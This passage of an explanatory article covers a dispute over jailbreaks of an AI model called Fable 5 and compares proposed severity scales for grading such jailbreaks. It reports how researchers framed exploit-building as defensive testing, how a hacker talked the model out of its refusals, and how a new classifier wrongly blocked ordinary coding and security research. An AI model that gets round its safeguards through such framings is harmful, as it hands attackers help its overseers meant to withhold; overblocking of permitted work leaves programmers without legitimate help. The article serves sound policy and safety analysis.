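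The new classifier wrongly blocked even more ordinary coding, and security research could also trigger the safeguards. Resilient Cyber describes the system switching from Fable 5 to the weaker model during its author's search for recent papers on jailbreaks.

### Which parts of the dispute were about the technique

Part of the argument concerned how the Amazon researchers had got their results. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to examine the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. An official who considered only how easy the technique was, and not her assessment of the outcome, would have good reason to be alarmed.

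In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris went further and argued that this was not a bypass, because the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, in which a programmer finds a flaw, fixes it and tests the fix. Fable 5's written rules don't quite settle the point. They allow debugging and the repair of known flaws but prohibit writing exploits. A convincing test of a repair has to try to trigger the flaw, so the same few lines of code can be a test or the beginning of an exploit, depending on who uses them. To that extent, the dispute was about a badly drawn boundary in the outcome model rather than an ingenious attack.

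Anthropic's main defense was about the outcome, that weaker models could produce the same results. This is a strong argument about the results in the report but a weaker one about the technique, because someone might use the technique on harder software and get results that no other model can match. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Testing whether the technique can expose those abilities would require flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

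The fix mostly targeted the technique. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a classifier that blocks a harmless result prevents very little harm, though it may also stop similar requests about more dangerous flaws. It also refused more requests from honest programmers. Anthropic was trying to get a model back on the market, and a figure of 99% is much easier to present to a government than an argument about what other models can do.

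A second claim that month shows how the two questions can get mixed up. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have freed the model and posted answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the hacker had only talked the model out of its own refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers in place. It added that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only public information. The point about classifiers concerns which safeguard failed, while the point about public information concerns what anybody gained, so either could be true without the other.

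AISI's testers had obtained help with finding and exploiting flaws, and Anthropic published this at the launch, three days before the export controls. Yet the model went offline because of the Amazon report. The public accounts don't give enough detail to rank the two findings, and officials had no agreed way to rank them either.

### How the draft severity scale works

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, written with partners that include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels, which are none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

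- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score goes to results that match the work of an expert or greatly speed one up, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
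- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person is keeping it secret, and the maximum if it is already public.

The capability gain axis concerns knowledge of hacking, while the ease of weaponization axis concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak might take a highly skilled prompter to reproduce and still yield nothing that a working hacker doesn't already know.

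#### Why zero gain ends the scoring

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0. Without this rule, adding the scores could rank a harmless jailbreak above a dangerous one because the harmless one is easier to find and use. For example, if every axis ran from 0 to 4, a famous prompt that gets a model to write a textbook attack on a database might score 0 for gain, 1 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, a total of 9. A secret technique that gives experts a powerful new ability might score 4, 3, 1 and 0, a total of 8.

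Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-0 to a database attack taken from common tutorials. It gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks.

The rule also makes the total very sensitive to whether the grader judges a gain to be "none" or "a little". If the grader decides that the textbook attack offers a slight gain and scores it 1 instead of 0, the total jumps from nothing to 10. That judgment was exactly the point in dispute in the Fable 5 case.

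#### Log4Shell before and after it was public

Anthropic's worked example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, the logging flaw from 2021. The scores below are invented but follow the draft's rules. They assume that the technique works on this one flaw and that whoever found it is keeping it secret.

| Axis | Just before the flaw became public | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because no other tool can find it | 0, because every scanner finds it |
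| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Not scored |
| Result | 6 points out of 16 | CJS-0 |

Six points out of 16 seems low for a flaw that put a large part of the world's software at risk. The draft allows for this by letting graders raise the calculated level, but not lower it. They can raise it for a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, like the one in this example, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others that are still open.

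A jailbreak's score can rise or fall after someone reports it, because its capability gain tends to shrink as other tools become as capable, while its discoverability tends to grow as word spreads.

### Outcome axes and attacker axes

Capability gain describes the outcome. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe the attackers, because they estimate how many people could use the technique and how soon. Breadth partly describes both, because it counts the harmful results a single technique can produce, and a broad technique saves an attacker from finding a new one for every task.

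Graders using the scale thus assess the outcome before the attacker, as in loss-first hazard analysis. Both methods have the advantage that a clever attack with a worthless result can't cause a panic if people accept the grade.

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
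| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How long a task can it complete? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Both proposals give a low score to abilities that are already widely available. CNAS adds a depth axis, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works on one question from one that works throughout a conversation or a long task by an agent. AISI reported its progress against Fable 5 in these same stages. Anthropic's draft would have to fit that difference into its other axes. CNAS also wants the government to match its response to the grade, from requiring a patch to cutting off public access, so that it doesn't have to improvise with export controls.

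### The scale's critics and a later proposal

Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and organizations spent years fixing flaws in order of their scores. Research later found that choosing flaws by severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing them at random, because a score doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. The US government has since replaced CVSS as the basis for its repair deadlines.

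According to the newsletter, the jailbreak scale is likely to have the same problem. One technique could work equally well on a customer service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's servers, but the damage would be very different. This objection seems right, but it supports adding information to the scale rather than abandoning it. A firm limit on payments caps the harm a refund agent can do under any jailbreak, and a score for the model alone can't account for that limit.

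The other objection, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play them down. They support the scale but would like independent experts to hear appeals. In the longer term, they want an outside organization to receive reports, grade them and coordinate fixes, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. Both find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have experience of the problem and a stake in how companies treat such reports.

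Independence matters most in grading capability gain, because a score of zero on that axis ends the assessment. Outsiders can also check this score fairly easily by giving the same task to other public models and comparing the answers, as long as the developer lets them see what the jailbroken model produced. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic invited the outside expert who examined the flaw.

Grading a jailbreak also depends on someone reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit Anthropic with an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, where anyone can send a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's program for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is much more closed, and participants need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. The published scale covers only cybersecurity, so there is neither an open channel nor a shared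 grading scale for these weapons, the subjects in which a single answer could do the most damage.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale in November 2026 that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Like Anthropic's draft, it borrows from CVSS. A common industry scale would avoid the outcome Resilient Cyber considers worst, where every company and regulator has its own. The proposal doesn't answer the objection about independence, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
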